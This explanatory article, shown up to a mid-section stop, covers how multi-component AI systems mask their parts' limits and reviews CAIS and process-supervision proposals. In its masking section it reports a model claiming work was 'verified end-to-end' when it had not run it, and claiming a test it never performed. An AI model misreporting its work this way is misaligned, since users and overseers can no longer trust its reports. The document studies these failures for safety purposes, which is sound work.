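# Multi-component AI systems whose parts show their limits

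## What the parts of an AI system are, and what it means for one to hide a limit

In a multi-component AI system, the answer depends on several parts working together. When a customer types a question into a company's support chat, a search index may fetch the relevant help pages, a language model write the reply, a filter screen it, and an employee take over difficult cases. Each part handles some inputs badly or not at all. The customer and the other parts can detect this only if something in the chain gives a sign of trouble.

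The research literature calls these arrangements compound AI systems. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues introduced the name in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a 2024 post on the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab's blog. They defined such a system as one that tackles AI tasks "using multiple interacting components", such as several calls to a model, a search engine or an external tool. By contrast, they used "AI model" to mean the statistical model alone, such as a network that predicts the next word or word fragment of a text.

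Developers build compound systems mostly because a single model has limits. A model's knowledge stops with its training data, so developers add a search over current documents. Training cannot guarantee that a model will avoid a given behaviour, so developers filter its output. A model may solve too few problems in one attempt, so developers sample many attempts and test each one. For example, AlphaCode 2, Google's programming system, generates up to a million candidate programs for one problem and then filters them. Each of these remedies also has limits.

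The usual parts are these:

- a model, which turns an input into a prediction or a text;
- a retriever, which searches a collection of documents and returns the passages that seem relevant;
- a tool, such as a calculator, a web browser or a program that runs code;
- a router, which chooses the model or person that handles a request;
- a checker, such as a content filter or a second model that compares an answer with the retrieved passages;
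- a human reviewer, who approves, corrects or takes over cases (in the customer-support system that Stryker, in *What are compound AI systems?*, describes for IBM, a model that gauges the customer's mood helps pick out cases for staff);
- an interface, through which the user sees the result.

All of these count as components here because each takes an input and passes on an output. Some definitions are narrower. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2026), a survey of more than 220 papers, represents a compound system as $f(L, C, D)$, where $L$ is the set of language models, $C$ the set of other components and $D$ the design that connects them. It describes each member of $C$ by its function, output and parameters. The notation has no entry for the inputs on which a component fails, so a designer who wanted to reason about limits would have to add one.

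One of Zaharia and colleagues' examples shows why the entry would be useful. When Google launched its Gemini model, it reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to compare models. Control code around the model sampled 32 answers with written reasoning for each question and returned the most popular choice if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it returned an answer that the model gave without written reasoning. The output is one choice either way, so a person who sees only that choice cannot tell whether enough of the samples agreed.

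### A referral service

This invented example, numbers included, follows a limit from one part to the next. A hospital receives 1,000 scanned referral letters a day from family doctors requesting specialist appointments. A service turns each letter into a priority note, a few lines for the booking office on how soon the patient should come in.

Four components work in turn. A text reader converts the scanned image of each letter into text. A record search takes the patient's name and date of birth from that text and fetches the medical history. A language model combines the letter and the history into a note. A clerk checks the notes before they go out. Sixty of the day's letters are handwritten, and the text reader cannot read them.

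The text reader's capability boundary is the line between the letters it can handle and the 60 it can't. The boundary always depends on a stated standard. A text reader that correctly reads nine out of ten handwritten words may be good enough to sort letters by department but far too inaccurate to copy a drug dose.

### Cannot, may not, cannot now

A component can fall short because it lacks the ability, because it lacks permission, or because something is temporarily out of service. The text reader can never read handwriting. The record search may be technically able to open psychiatric files but not have permission to. When the records database is down, the same search finds nothing, even for a patient whose history it would normally find.

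These limits call for different responses. A letter that the text reader cannot read should go to someone who can. A psychiatric file should go to someone with authority to open it, not to a better search tool. An outage may only require trying again an hour later. If the language model receives only an empty history, it has no basis for choosing among these responses and may well treat the patient as having no history.

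HTTP, the protocol by which browsers and servers exchange pages, has separate codes for different reasons a request fails. Under the RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics* (2022), a server returns 501 when it does not support the function a request needs, 403 when it understood the request but refuses to fulfil it, and 503 when overload or maintenance temporarily prevents it from answering. After a 403, the client should not automatically repeat the request with the same credentials. For errors on the server's side, the server should explain whether the condition is temporary or permanent, and the browser should show that explanation to the user. A server acting as a go-between returns 502 when it receives an invalid response from the server behind it, so the client can tell that the problem arose further along the chain.

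Even this standard does not always separate inability from refusal. Code 400 covers requests that a server "cannot or will not process". A server may also conceal a forbidden page by returning 404, the code for a page it did not find.

Language models describe their limits in prose, which is easier to misread than a code. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into two main branches, those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasons models give more finely, into a claimed lack of capability, the provider's rules, and the wrongness of the request itself. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 exchanges and agreed perfectly on whether the model had complied and, when it had not, on the reason it gave, so people can tell the stated reasons apart. However, the capability category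 includes both missing tools or data and things no language model could do, so it does not separate an outage from a lasting inability.

A stated reason is also only text that the model wrote. Li and colleagues note that models often say one thing and do another. A reply may declare a refusal and then carry out the task, or agree to the task and then not do it, so they judged compliance by what the reply delivered. They also mention models that reinterpret a request as a harmless one without telling the user, who then receives an answer to a different question.

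### Masking, and two runs of the same service

That last behaviour is an example of masking. A component masks a limit when it reaches the limit and passes on an output that gives no sign of this. A boundary is transparent when the designers state the limit in advance or the component signals that it has reached the limit, so that the next component or the user can act.

The referral service receives the same set of letters on two days. On both days, the 940 printed letters lead to correct notes, and staff make no mistakes with the handwritten letters they read.

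On the first day, the text reader flags all 60 handwritten letters and passes on no text for them. Staff read the scans and write those notes themselves. On the second day, the text reader cannot flag letters, so it outputs its most probable characters for each of the 60. The language model receives text that looks like any other text and writes fluent notes from it. If a doctor wrote that the patient had lost 12 kg, the text might read 1.2 kg, and the case might be recorded as routine. All 60 notes are wrong. The clerk catches and corrects 20, and the other 40 go out.

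| | Text reader flags | Text reader guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Printed letters with correct notes | 940 | 940 |
| Handwritten letters flagged | 60 | 0 |
| Handwritten letters that staff read from the start | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong notes that the clerk catches | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong notes sent out | 0 | 40 |

The text reader is equally bad at handwriting on both days. A manager who counts only the letters processed without staff help would prefer the second day, with 1,000 against 940. An average error rate does not help much either. On the second day, 4% of the notes are wrong overall, but the rate is 0% for printed letters and 67% for handwritten ones, so all the errors affect patients whose doctors write by hand.

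The 40 notes are silent failures because their final outputs were wrong and no component flagged them. The 20 notes that the clerk caught are not silent failures, although the text reader did the same thing in both cases.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is a standard reference in dependability engineering that describes how such an error spreads. It defines a user as any system that receives a service from another, so the language model is a user of the text reader, just as the booking office is a user of the whole system. When a component delivers incorrect output, its failure becomes an external fault for the next component and can cause errors there. In the paper's terms, a system trusts another more when it has fewer means of tolerating the other's failures, and this trust may be "unthinking or unwilling".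 The language model does not receive the scan, so it cannot check a weight against it and depends almost completely on the text reader. The clerk, who has some means of noticing errors, caught a third of them.

The first day is idealised. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a mechanism for detecting failures can itself fail, by missing a failure or raising a false alarm. If the text reader also flagged a tenth of the printed letters, staff would have 94 more letters to read and would have reason to want the flags removed.

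### What masking is not

Deception requires an intent to make someone believe something false, and what happened on the second day could happen without that intent. The text reader's output format may let it report characters but not doubt, because nobody thought about handwriting when they designed it. The definition of masking therefore leaves intent out. Heller (2026) does the same in *The Capability Boundary Principle*, which contrasts transparent with concealed boundaries and says that the concealment "is not deception".

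Masking can be deliberate, as when a supplier removes the flags because customers complain about them. The supplier may also be deceiving those customers. A server that returns 404 for a forbidden page also conceals the limit intentionally, but the HTTP standard defines 404 to mean that the server either did not find the page or will not disclose that it exists. A client that follows the standard therefore receives no false statement, though it still cannot tell which limit it has met. The designers had a reason to want this ambiguity.

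In graceful degradation, by contrast, service gets worse and the system reports it. Avižienis and colleagues describe degraded modes, such as slow, limited or emergency service, in which a system still offers part of what its users need and signals the reduction to them. Suppose the records database goes down and the referral service keeps writing notes from the letters alone. The service has degraded gracefully if each note includes the line "written without the patient's history", but it has masked the outage if it sends otherwise identical notes without that line.

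Dependability engineers use two of these terms differently. To them, masking means that spare components compensate for an error so that the result stays correct, as when two working sensors outvote a broken third. This is usually desirable, but Avižienis and colleagues warn that it can hide a gradual loss of the spares, which is why practical designs add error detection. They call a failure silent when no output arrives, and would call what happened to the 40 patients an unsignalled failure.

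### Hiding how a part works and hiding whether it worked

Well-designed software components also hide things, so masking a limit can look like ordinary tidiness. The classic statement of this design principle is in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972). Parnas used the example of a small program that produces an index by alphabetically listing every rotation of the words in each line of a text. He divided the program into modules in two ways.

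The conventional division had a module for each step of the work: input, rotation, sorting and output. All of these modules depended on how the program stored lines in memory, with four characters packed into each machine word, so changing the packing meant changing every module. In the other division, only the line-storage module depended on this format. The rest of the program called that module to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 10, without relying on how it found the character. A change of packing then affected only that module. Parnas called this criterion information hiding. Each module conceals a design decision that may change, and its interface reveals as little as possible about its inner workings.

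The same module hid its storage method but made its limits visible to every caller. Parnas restricted how other modules could call it, and a call that broke a restriction would "trap", passing control to an error-handling routine that the caller had to supply. Other routines reported how many lines the module held and how many words were in each, so a caller could check before making a request.

Parnas and Würges (1976), in *Response to undesired events in software systems*, extended this to errors that occur while a program runs, which they expected even in programs proved correct. In their scheme, a module reports an error in terms of the interface its caller already uses, so programmers can respond without knowing how the module works. The text reader, for example, would send a message such as "page 2 unreadable, no text supplied". The record search and the language model could act on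 that message without any information about image recognition, and engineers could replace the text reader with a better one without rewriting either component.

The second half of the rule is harder to follow for text readers and language models. Parnas's module can detect a bad call with a simple comparison, such as when the caller requests line 50 and there are only 40 lines. A text reader has no such comparison for a handwritten dose. It has to estimate, from the same image, whether the characters it produced are right, and handwriting that causes a misreading may also make that estimate wrong.

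## How a part's limit gets hidden from the rest of the system

Parnas's line-storage module interrupted its caller whenever a request broke the rules. Many AI components have no comparable check. Even where a sign of trouble exists, it can disappear in the text a model writes, the code around a component, a later component's repairs, a summary, or the average a manager reads.

### An answer in the right form

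A language model that cannot do a task, or does not do it, can still return text in the form the task called for. Suppose each note in the referral service has a field for the number of weeks the patient can wait. If a letter gives no basis for any number, the model can still write "6", and the booking software will accept it like any other whole number. The field has no option for showing that the number lacks a basis, so the warning is already missing from the model's output.

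Checking the format of a system's output catches only some of its failures. *MASLab* (2025), a shared codebase for comparing multi-agent systems, sorted the failures of AgentVerse, which recruits a team of agents (language models that work in several steps and can use tools) for each task. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, 52.89% of the failures were format errors, where the system gave no final answer because some output broke the required format. The other 47.11% were wrong answers. A program can detect a format error without knowing the subject, but it can't tell a wrong answer from a right one that way. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, and they ran it on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, so the split may be quite different elsewhere. Still, forcing such a model to follow the format may turn some visible failures into wrong answers that a format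 check would miss.

Much stronger models also report work they have not done. For its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic examined 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In one, a user asked the model to rebuild a revenue report. The model ran several checks that inspect a workflow without executing it, and all of them passed. The job also required running the workflow. The model never did this, but told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow straight away, and it failed.

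In another case, the model was helping find bugs in a store of passwords and access keys. It opened a test session to see whether two keys with the same name could get mixed up, did nothing in it, and then wrote in its findings that one customer's requests could go through with another customer's keys. When the user asked for proof, the model checked the session log and found no events. The empty log showed that no test had been run, but the user had received only the written findings.

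Of the 886 uses, Anthropic found 16 in which the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, 41 in which it stated an unverified guess as fact, and 3 in which it invented key details. These counts are rough because Anthropic used Claude to pick out the problems, and they may be too low. In both cases above, the falsehood was discovered because the user ran the workflow or asked a question. A false report that nobody tests leaves less evidence in the transcript for a grader to find. The behaviour also occurs in sessions that didn't go badly. In one session that Anthropic selected as close to the median in value, the model presented a code change as "verified by tonight's run" when it had altered the code after that run.

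### An error that code turns into a success

Programs usually announce their failures. When the records database is down, the software that queries it raises an exception, a signal that halts the program unless some other code handles it. Programmers write such handling so that one failed lookup does not stop the whole service. A careless version for the record search might look like this:

```python
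try:
    history = fetch_history(patient)
except DatabaseError:
    history = []
return {"status": "ok", "history": history}
```

The database could not answer the request, but the output is a status of "ok" and an empty list. The language model would receive the same output for a patient who had never visited the hospital. The fourth line replaced an accurate warning with the empty list, and the last line added a false report of success.

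Returning "history unavailable" as the status would preserve the warning, but every component that calls the record search would need instructions for handling it. The careless version saves programmers that work and passes any test in which the database is running.

A search for errors can hide them in a similar way. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked the model to monitor a change they had just launched to a live service. The model searched the logs for one error name, found no matches, and reported that the first six minutes looked healthy. Meanwhile, about 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. The search worked correctly, but the model wrongly took its result to mean that there were no errors at all.

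*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a survey of practitioners that ranks failures "visible only through instrumentation" as the most underdetected class of risk in live systems. Instrumentation means the logs and measurements that engineers add to observe a program. The ranking is plausible, but it reflects the judgement of practitioners, who know only about the failures they eventually found.

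### Repairs that hide the fault

A later component can also hide an earlier one's limit by compensating for it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe how this happens, drawing on their experience as engineers at Google. A team has a model $m_a$ that solves problem $A$ and needs a solution to a slightly different problem $A'$. Training a new model is slow, so the team trains a small model $m'_a$ that takes the output of $m_a$ and learns a correction to it. Another team may then build a correction on top of $m'_a$, and so on. The paper calls this a correction cascade.

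Suppose the referral service uses a bought-in model that scores each letter's urgency from 0 to 100, and its scores for children are 10 points too low. The hospital adds a step that raises every child's score by 10, so the booking office receives correct scores and never sees the fault. A year later, the supplier fixes the model. The fix makes the system worse, because the hospital's step still adds 10 points and every child's score is now 10 points too high.

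Sculley and colleagues call this an improvement deadlock, because making any one component more accurate can harm the whole system. They suggest either teaching the original model to tell the cases apart, for example by giving it the patient's age as an input, or accepting the drawbacks of a separate model.

Only components downstream of the repair receive the corrected scores. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, often by reading it from a log file. If the hospital's staffing team plans next month's clinics from the logged scores, it will be using uncorrected scores and will schedule too little time for children. The scoring model's owners cannot warn the team because they do not know it uses the scores. Restricting access to the output would reveal such consumers.

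Sculley and colleagues also criticise passing predictions as bare numbers. They argue that in a robust system, a prediction would come with information about the model that produced it and how the prediction should be used. A score labelled "too low for children" would have alerted the staffing team. They draw on experience and do not count how often these problems occur.

Language models make this kind of repair without being designed to. When a text reader outputs "pat1ent has lo5t we1ght", a clerk can see that the scan was bad. A language model may correct the sentence without flagging the change, and the clerk then loses that reason to distrust the dose in the next line.

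### Caveats that disappear at a handoff

Components often pass on a summary instead of everything they have. Suppose an X-ray report attached to a letter reads "possible hairline fracture, image unclear, repeat advised". One agent shortens this to "hairline fracture" and passes only those two words to the agent that writes the note. The second agent never receives the full report, so it can't tell that the finding was uncertain.

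Anthropic's monitoring case includes a handoff of this kind. Mythos 5 sent a subagent, a separate copy of the model, to investigate part of the incident. The subagent reported an alert that had fired about four minutes before the launch, and the main model told the user that the alert was part of the incident. The launch could hardly have caused an alert that came before it. The subagent's report included the time, but the main model did not check it until the user questioned the claim.

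A later agent can also add confidence that the evidence does not support. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents worked one after another. The later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In a second case, agents critiqued each other's forecasts, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

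A coordinating agent that cross-checks the messages it receives from other agents can more than make up for what each message leaves out. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget equal. Among other errors, it measured context omission, where an agent fails to use something established earlier that it needs for the current step. The rate was 15.8–25.2% for single agents but 8.3% for teams in which a coordinating agent assigned the work and combined the results.

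### A weak group inside a good average

An evaluation reduces thousands of results to one number. The referral service's 4% error rate hid a 67% error rate on handwritten letters. A manager who sees only the average can make the problem worse by acting on it.

Suppose a different text reader leads to 47 wrong notes from 940 printed letters and 30 from 60 handwritten ones, an overall error rate of 7.7%. A new version leads to 20 wrong notes from the printed letters and 48 from the handwritten ones, an overall rate of 6.8%. The manager installs the new version because it is better on average, but the error rate for patients with handwritten letters rises from 50% to 80%. Any component that uses the average, such as a router choosing between the two versions, would make the same choice.

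Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents scored 0.3% lower than single agents when averaged over all task sets and structures. This average hides large differences. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than single agents, while on a planning task set in the game Minecraft, teams whose members worked separately scored 70% lower.

The usual remedy is to report results for each subgroup, which Sculley and colleagues also recommend. Someone has to think of the subgroup in advance and have enough cases from it. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination in two of their six task sets, and estimate that a typical score in those two sets could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

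### What studies of failing agent teams count

The best-known attempt to classify failures in agent teams is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers read more than 150 traces, the full records of what a team's agents wrote and did, from five systems. They labelled each problem they saw and grouped the labels into types. When three annotators first applied the draft categories to the same five traces, their agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.88 after several rounds of rewriting the definitions. The researchers also set up a language model to do the labelling, and it agreed with the human experts at 0.77.

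The final list has 14 types of failure in three groups. In the April 2025 version, based on more than 200 traces, 41.77% of the failures concerned the system's specification, such as an agent disobeying its task or repeating steps. Another 36.94% arose between agents, for example when one withheld information or ignored another's input. The remaining 21.30% concerned verification, where a system stopped too early or checked too little or incorrectly. The researchers later collected more traces, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the total at 1,642 from seven systems.

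MAST records what went wrong but not whether any component flagged it, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of failures that were silent. The closest figure is the 21.30% of failures in its verification group, but this understates the role of checking, because every failed run got past whatever checks the system had unless the system openly gave up. That includes runs where the original mistake was a misread instruction.

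The numbers also come from particular systems. Six of them, using GPT-4o and Claude 3, failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. These rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers spread the six systems over five benchmarks. Both models are also more than two years old. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, because many come from how designers organise the team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that the agents within each MAST system share a coordinator and a workspace. When each agent keeps private records instead, some of MAST's failure types cannot occur and new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the capability it needs.

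### What hidden errors cost a chain

Suppose a task needs four components and each is right 90% of the time. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents working on different subtasks provide no backup for one another, so the whole task succeeds only if all of them do. If errors are independent, meaning that an error by one component makes an error by another neither more nor less likely, the chance of success is

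$$0.9^4 \approx 0.656,$$

or about 66%. Now suppose that each component flags 80% of its errors and that someone fixes every flagged error before the next component starts. Each step is then right in $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$ of cases, and the chain succeeds with probability $0.98^4 \approx 0.922$, or about 92%. None of the components has become any more accurate.

The flags are useful even if nobody can fix the errors they mark. If the chain stops at the first flag, it finishes $0.92^4 \approx 71.6\%$ of cases. Its answer is right in 65.6% of all cases and wrong without warning in 6.0%.

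| | Right | Stopped with a flag | Wrong without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 65.6% | 0% | 34.4% |
| 80% of errors flagged, chain stops | 65.6% | 28.4% | 6.0% |
| 80% of errors flagged and fixed | 92.2% | 0% | 7.8% |

Stopping at a flag produces slightly fewer silent failures than fixing the error and continuing, because a chain that continues can still make an unflagged error later. The table also assumes no false alarms.

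Different components' errors are rarely independent. If all four components fail on the same tenth of the inputs, the chain without flags succeeds 90% of the time. If their errors never coincide, it succeeds only 60% of the time. Overlapping errors therefore help a chain in which every part is necessary. But they do harm when one component is supposed to check another, because the checker then fails on the cases where its user needs it. The 80% may also vary by type of input. A text reader could flag nearly all its errors on faint print and almost none on handwriting, so the flags would rarely help patients with handwritten letters.

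The calculation also treats each component's 90% as fixed, although engineers usually measure it on clean inputs, and a component may do worse on another component's output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* also notes that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. For example, a text reader might write 3 April as 03/04, with the day first, while the record search reads the month first. The search then looks for 4 March, even though both components meet their specifications.

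Agents also influence one another. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and measured the share of agents that had adopted it after each message. In teams that worked as a chain, the error moved from one agent to the next and the share rose in steps. The paper's model assumes that repeated exposure makes adoption more likely. For example, if each exposure had an independent 30% chance of persuading an agent, three exposures would have a $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ chance of persuading it. An error planted in an agent's instructions probably carries more authority than an ordinary slip, so the experiment may exaggerate how easily natural errors spread.

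Larger models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to more capable models writing more persuasive reasons, which makes other agents more likely to defer to them.

Kim and colleagues tried to measure how much errors grow in different team structures. In independent teams, the members never communicate, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigns and checks the work. In decentralised teams, the members debate each other. Hybrid teams combine a coordinator with some direct communication between members. The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times.

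The figure of 17 is an estimate of how much extra computing work comes from coordination failures, based on the amount of text in the traces. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks. Kim and colleagues define a separate ratio for wrong answers, the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column below shows this ratio calculated from their overall success rates.

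| Structure | Tasks solved | Extra-work factor | Error rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

By this measure, the independent teams did clearly worse than a single agent, and the rest did about as well. Checking still seems to matter, since teams with the three structures that let agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6% more. But the extra-work factor is a weak predictor of a team's success. It had no statistically significant effect of its own on the share of tasks solved once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency and the volume of messages.

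## Proposals for building AI from bounded, specialised parts

Designers who want a system's limits to show can start by deciding how to divide the work before they build any components. If each part has one narrow job, engineers can test it on that job, and a request for anything else should stand out. Several researchers have proposed building even very capable AI this way. Critics doubt that such systems can compete with a single general-purpose model, or that a system made of safe parts will be safe.

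### Comprehensive AI Services

The fullest of these proposals is Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, route planning and engineering design, rather than as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world, as many writers on AI safety had. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources. Some would develop new services, so the collection could take on any task even though no single service could.

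Drexler expected the inside of each service to stay opaque, as neural networks mostly are, so he proposed controlling services from the outside. Designers choose what information a service receives, what it keeps after finishing a task and how much computing power it may use. A service cannot pass on information it never had, even if it encodes its messages.

Boundaries also let engineers log a planning system's requests for chemistry, because the system has to call a separate chemistry service instead of containing its own. Drexler's example is a system that organises food production. Its requests about preparing and delivering food are unremarkable, but a request about making neurotoxins to put in food might trigger a warning.

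People choose the tasks, judge the results and guide each application. Drexler thought basic research on components needed little human intervention because its outputs do not act directly on the world.

Engineers could find a component's limits by testing it on its own. Drexler also sketched a map on which software would plot every task and service as a point, with the distance between a task and a service predicting how well the service would do the task. If a task fell in a gap, far from every service, the system could pass it to a slower service that trains a new component. Users would then learn of the limit before they received a bad answer. However, the map has to be accurate where there is little data, which is also where the gaps are. For example, it might place a handwritten referral letter right beside the text reader because of its similarity to other referral letters, even if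 the reader can't read handwriting.

### What language models changed

Part of Drexler's 2019 argument was that developers who optimise a system will strip out abilities it doesn't need, because those abilities use resources. He reasoned that an efficient translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". Large language models have developed differently, and the same model can translate, write code and answer medical questions.

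Drexler revisited his proposal for specialised systems that provide specialised services four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had argued that a single general agent would be needlessly complex to build, but he now thought language models had undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". General agents seemed likely to him to arrive, even though services had made them less valuable. He still defended specialised roles, because developers can fit a general model to a narrow task with extra training and instructions.

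A system that can only translate produces nothing usable when it receives a route-planning request, so its failure is obvious. A language model instructed only to translate might plan a route anyway, and plan it badly. Its instructions and permissions, not its ability, set the limits of its role, and it can produce plausible answers both inside and outside those limits.

### Would an integrated system win?

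The main objection, which Ngo (2019) put as a dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes the economic case for agents. A tool AI gives people information and leaves them to act on it, while an agent AI acts on its own. An agent saves the time people would spend approving each step. It can also choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run, and this may make it better even at answering questions. Ngo expected similar pressure inside companies. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive in the process. People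 removed from the process for speed would no longer be there to receive a warning.

Ngo also doubted that many tasks divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he drew on wide background knowledge and kept revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it connects to the rest, not to modules themselves. In end-to-end training, developers adjust a whole system according to its final results and let it form its own internal divisions. Ngo noted that this already outcompeted other approaches in 2019, because people do not understand the best internal structures well enough to design them. He added that merging services is more efficient if many of them need the same abilities.

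In the referral service, an end-to-end model could write the priority note directly from the scan. It would still have the image when it interpreted the doctor's words, so it might read some handwriting that the separate text reader can't. But there would be no intermediate text for a clerk to compare with the letter, and no obvious place to attach the message "page 2 unreadable".

Suppose this model gets 45 of the 60 handwritten letters right and 15 wrong, and flags none. Compared with the text reader that flags all 60, it saves staff from reading 60 letters but produces 15 wrong notes without warning. If nobody corrects those notes, using this model is worthwhile only if one wrong note does less harm than having staff read four letters. A wrong note about an urgent referral almost certainly does more harm than that.

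In his 2019 report, Drexler accepted end-to-end training within a service but doubted that it could produce a whole general system, since witty conversation and skilful driving have too little in common for developers to train them as one task. He also argued that separate components learn things that a single task rarely teaches. For example, a system trained only on roads may seldom see a child chase a ball, which is common in playgrounds. Both arguments are weaker now that developers train one model on very broad data, because such a model can learn about playgrounds too. His later observation that the systems people use still have parts has held up better, since developers who deploy language models surround them with tools and other models.

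Kim and colleagues found mixed results for teams of agents, which suggests that the answer depends on the task. But those teams split work among general models, so the experiment does not test components built for one job.

### Proposers, critics and implementers

Drexler's later proposal, *The Open Agency Model* (2023), divides the work by role instead of by subject. Some models generate diverse proposals, others critique them and help choose among them, and a third group of agents carries out the chosen actions. An open agency has fairly stable patterns of delegation, unlike the loose pool of services in CAIS. A companion article, *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, assigns these roles to language models and limits each model to a task with a definite end.

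The parts interact through the proposals. The companion article recommends favouring proposals that come with clear explanations and survive scrutiny. Since the critics only help with the selection, a person can see the rejected options and the criticisms when making the final choice. A limit would become visible when the proposals differ widely or a critic finds a flaw. To discourage critics from going easy on the proposers, Drexler suggests that the critics compete to find errors, have different knowledge and keep no memory of earlier rounds.

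These designs depend on what the critics receive. Suppose three models propose a priority for the patient whose 12 kg weight loss became 1.2 kg in the garbled text, and a fourth criticises their reasoning. If all four work from that text, the proposals may agree perfectly and the critic can check the argument but not the weight, so at least one critic needs the original scan.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

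A system can do harm even when each of its parts does its own job safely. Suppose one component of a hospital's booking system cancels appointments that patients have not confirmed by text message within a day, and another gives free slots to the most urgent patients on the waiting list. Both rules are reasonable, but together they take appointments from patients without mobile phones and give them to others, and neither component has made an error it could report.

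Ngo's version of the problem concerns the component that must combine the services for new tasks. To do that well, it needs a broad understanding of the world and the ability to monitor long plans. If this overseer pursues a goal of its own, it can use all the harmless services to achieve that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. The dispute is then again about whether a system divided this way can compete.

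Drexler conceded much of this. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that coupled services might develop risky, unintended agent-like behaviour. But he argued that studying a system of stable components and avoiding the arrangements that misbehave would be easier than controlling an agent that rewrites itself. Engineers can also see the calls between services, whereas a single model may combine the same abilities internally. In Drexler's open agency work, safety depends on the whole collection of systems, which together should make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve. He adds that this may take a degree of human coordination that is hard to get.

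Ngo thought a very capable system of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent, but he doubted that people would stop at building services.

### Supervising the steps instead of the result

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or models can answer a hard question by splitting it into small sub-questions, each of which a worker can answer without seeing the rest of the problem. Ought, a research organisation, worked on the idea for several years. Two of its leaders, Stuhlmüller and Byun, made a related case for process-based systems in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). People understand and supervise each step of a process-based system, whereas developers train an outcome-based system as a whole on whether the final result was good.

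They gave two main reasons for preferring the second. For some important questions, such as long-range forecasts, results come too late to be useful for training. A system trained on results may also learn to game the measure of success, which becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

In the referral service, "How soon should this patient come in?" might be split into three questions. What symptoms does the letter report? How much weight has the patient lost, and over what period? What does the hospital's guidance recommend for those symptoms and that weight loss? Each worker receives a question and returns a written answer, and a doctor can approve the split and inspect any step. If the worker on the second question answers "the number is unreadable", the final step is visibly missing that information, whereas a model that writes the whole note at once can simply leave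 the weight out.

Ngo thought his doubts about tasks that do not divide probably also counted against iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which developers repeatedly train a model to imitate what a team of its own copies achieves by splitting up a question. He thought they counted less strongly against IDA than against CAIS, because IDA allows many layers of division that people cannot follow, as long as people can do the smallest subtasks. That makes IDA more flexible, but it also gives up some of the inspection that made process supervision attractive.

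A supervisor may also see only a description of each step. Mythos 5 claimed to have verified a workflow that it never ran, and that claim is what a supervisor would want to read. Process supervision therefore needs evidence from outside the model's account, such as the log of what ran.

### Registered parts and a controlling layer

Recent designs for agent systems put much of this evidence in ordinary software around the models. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that reliability depends first on architecture. His design has eight kinds of components: a goal manager, a planner, a tool router, an executor, memory, verifiers, a safety monitor and logs. The planner, often a language model, can propose any action, but the other components control whether the action goes ahead.

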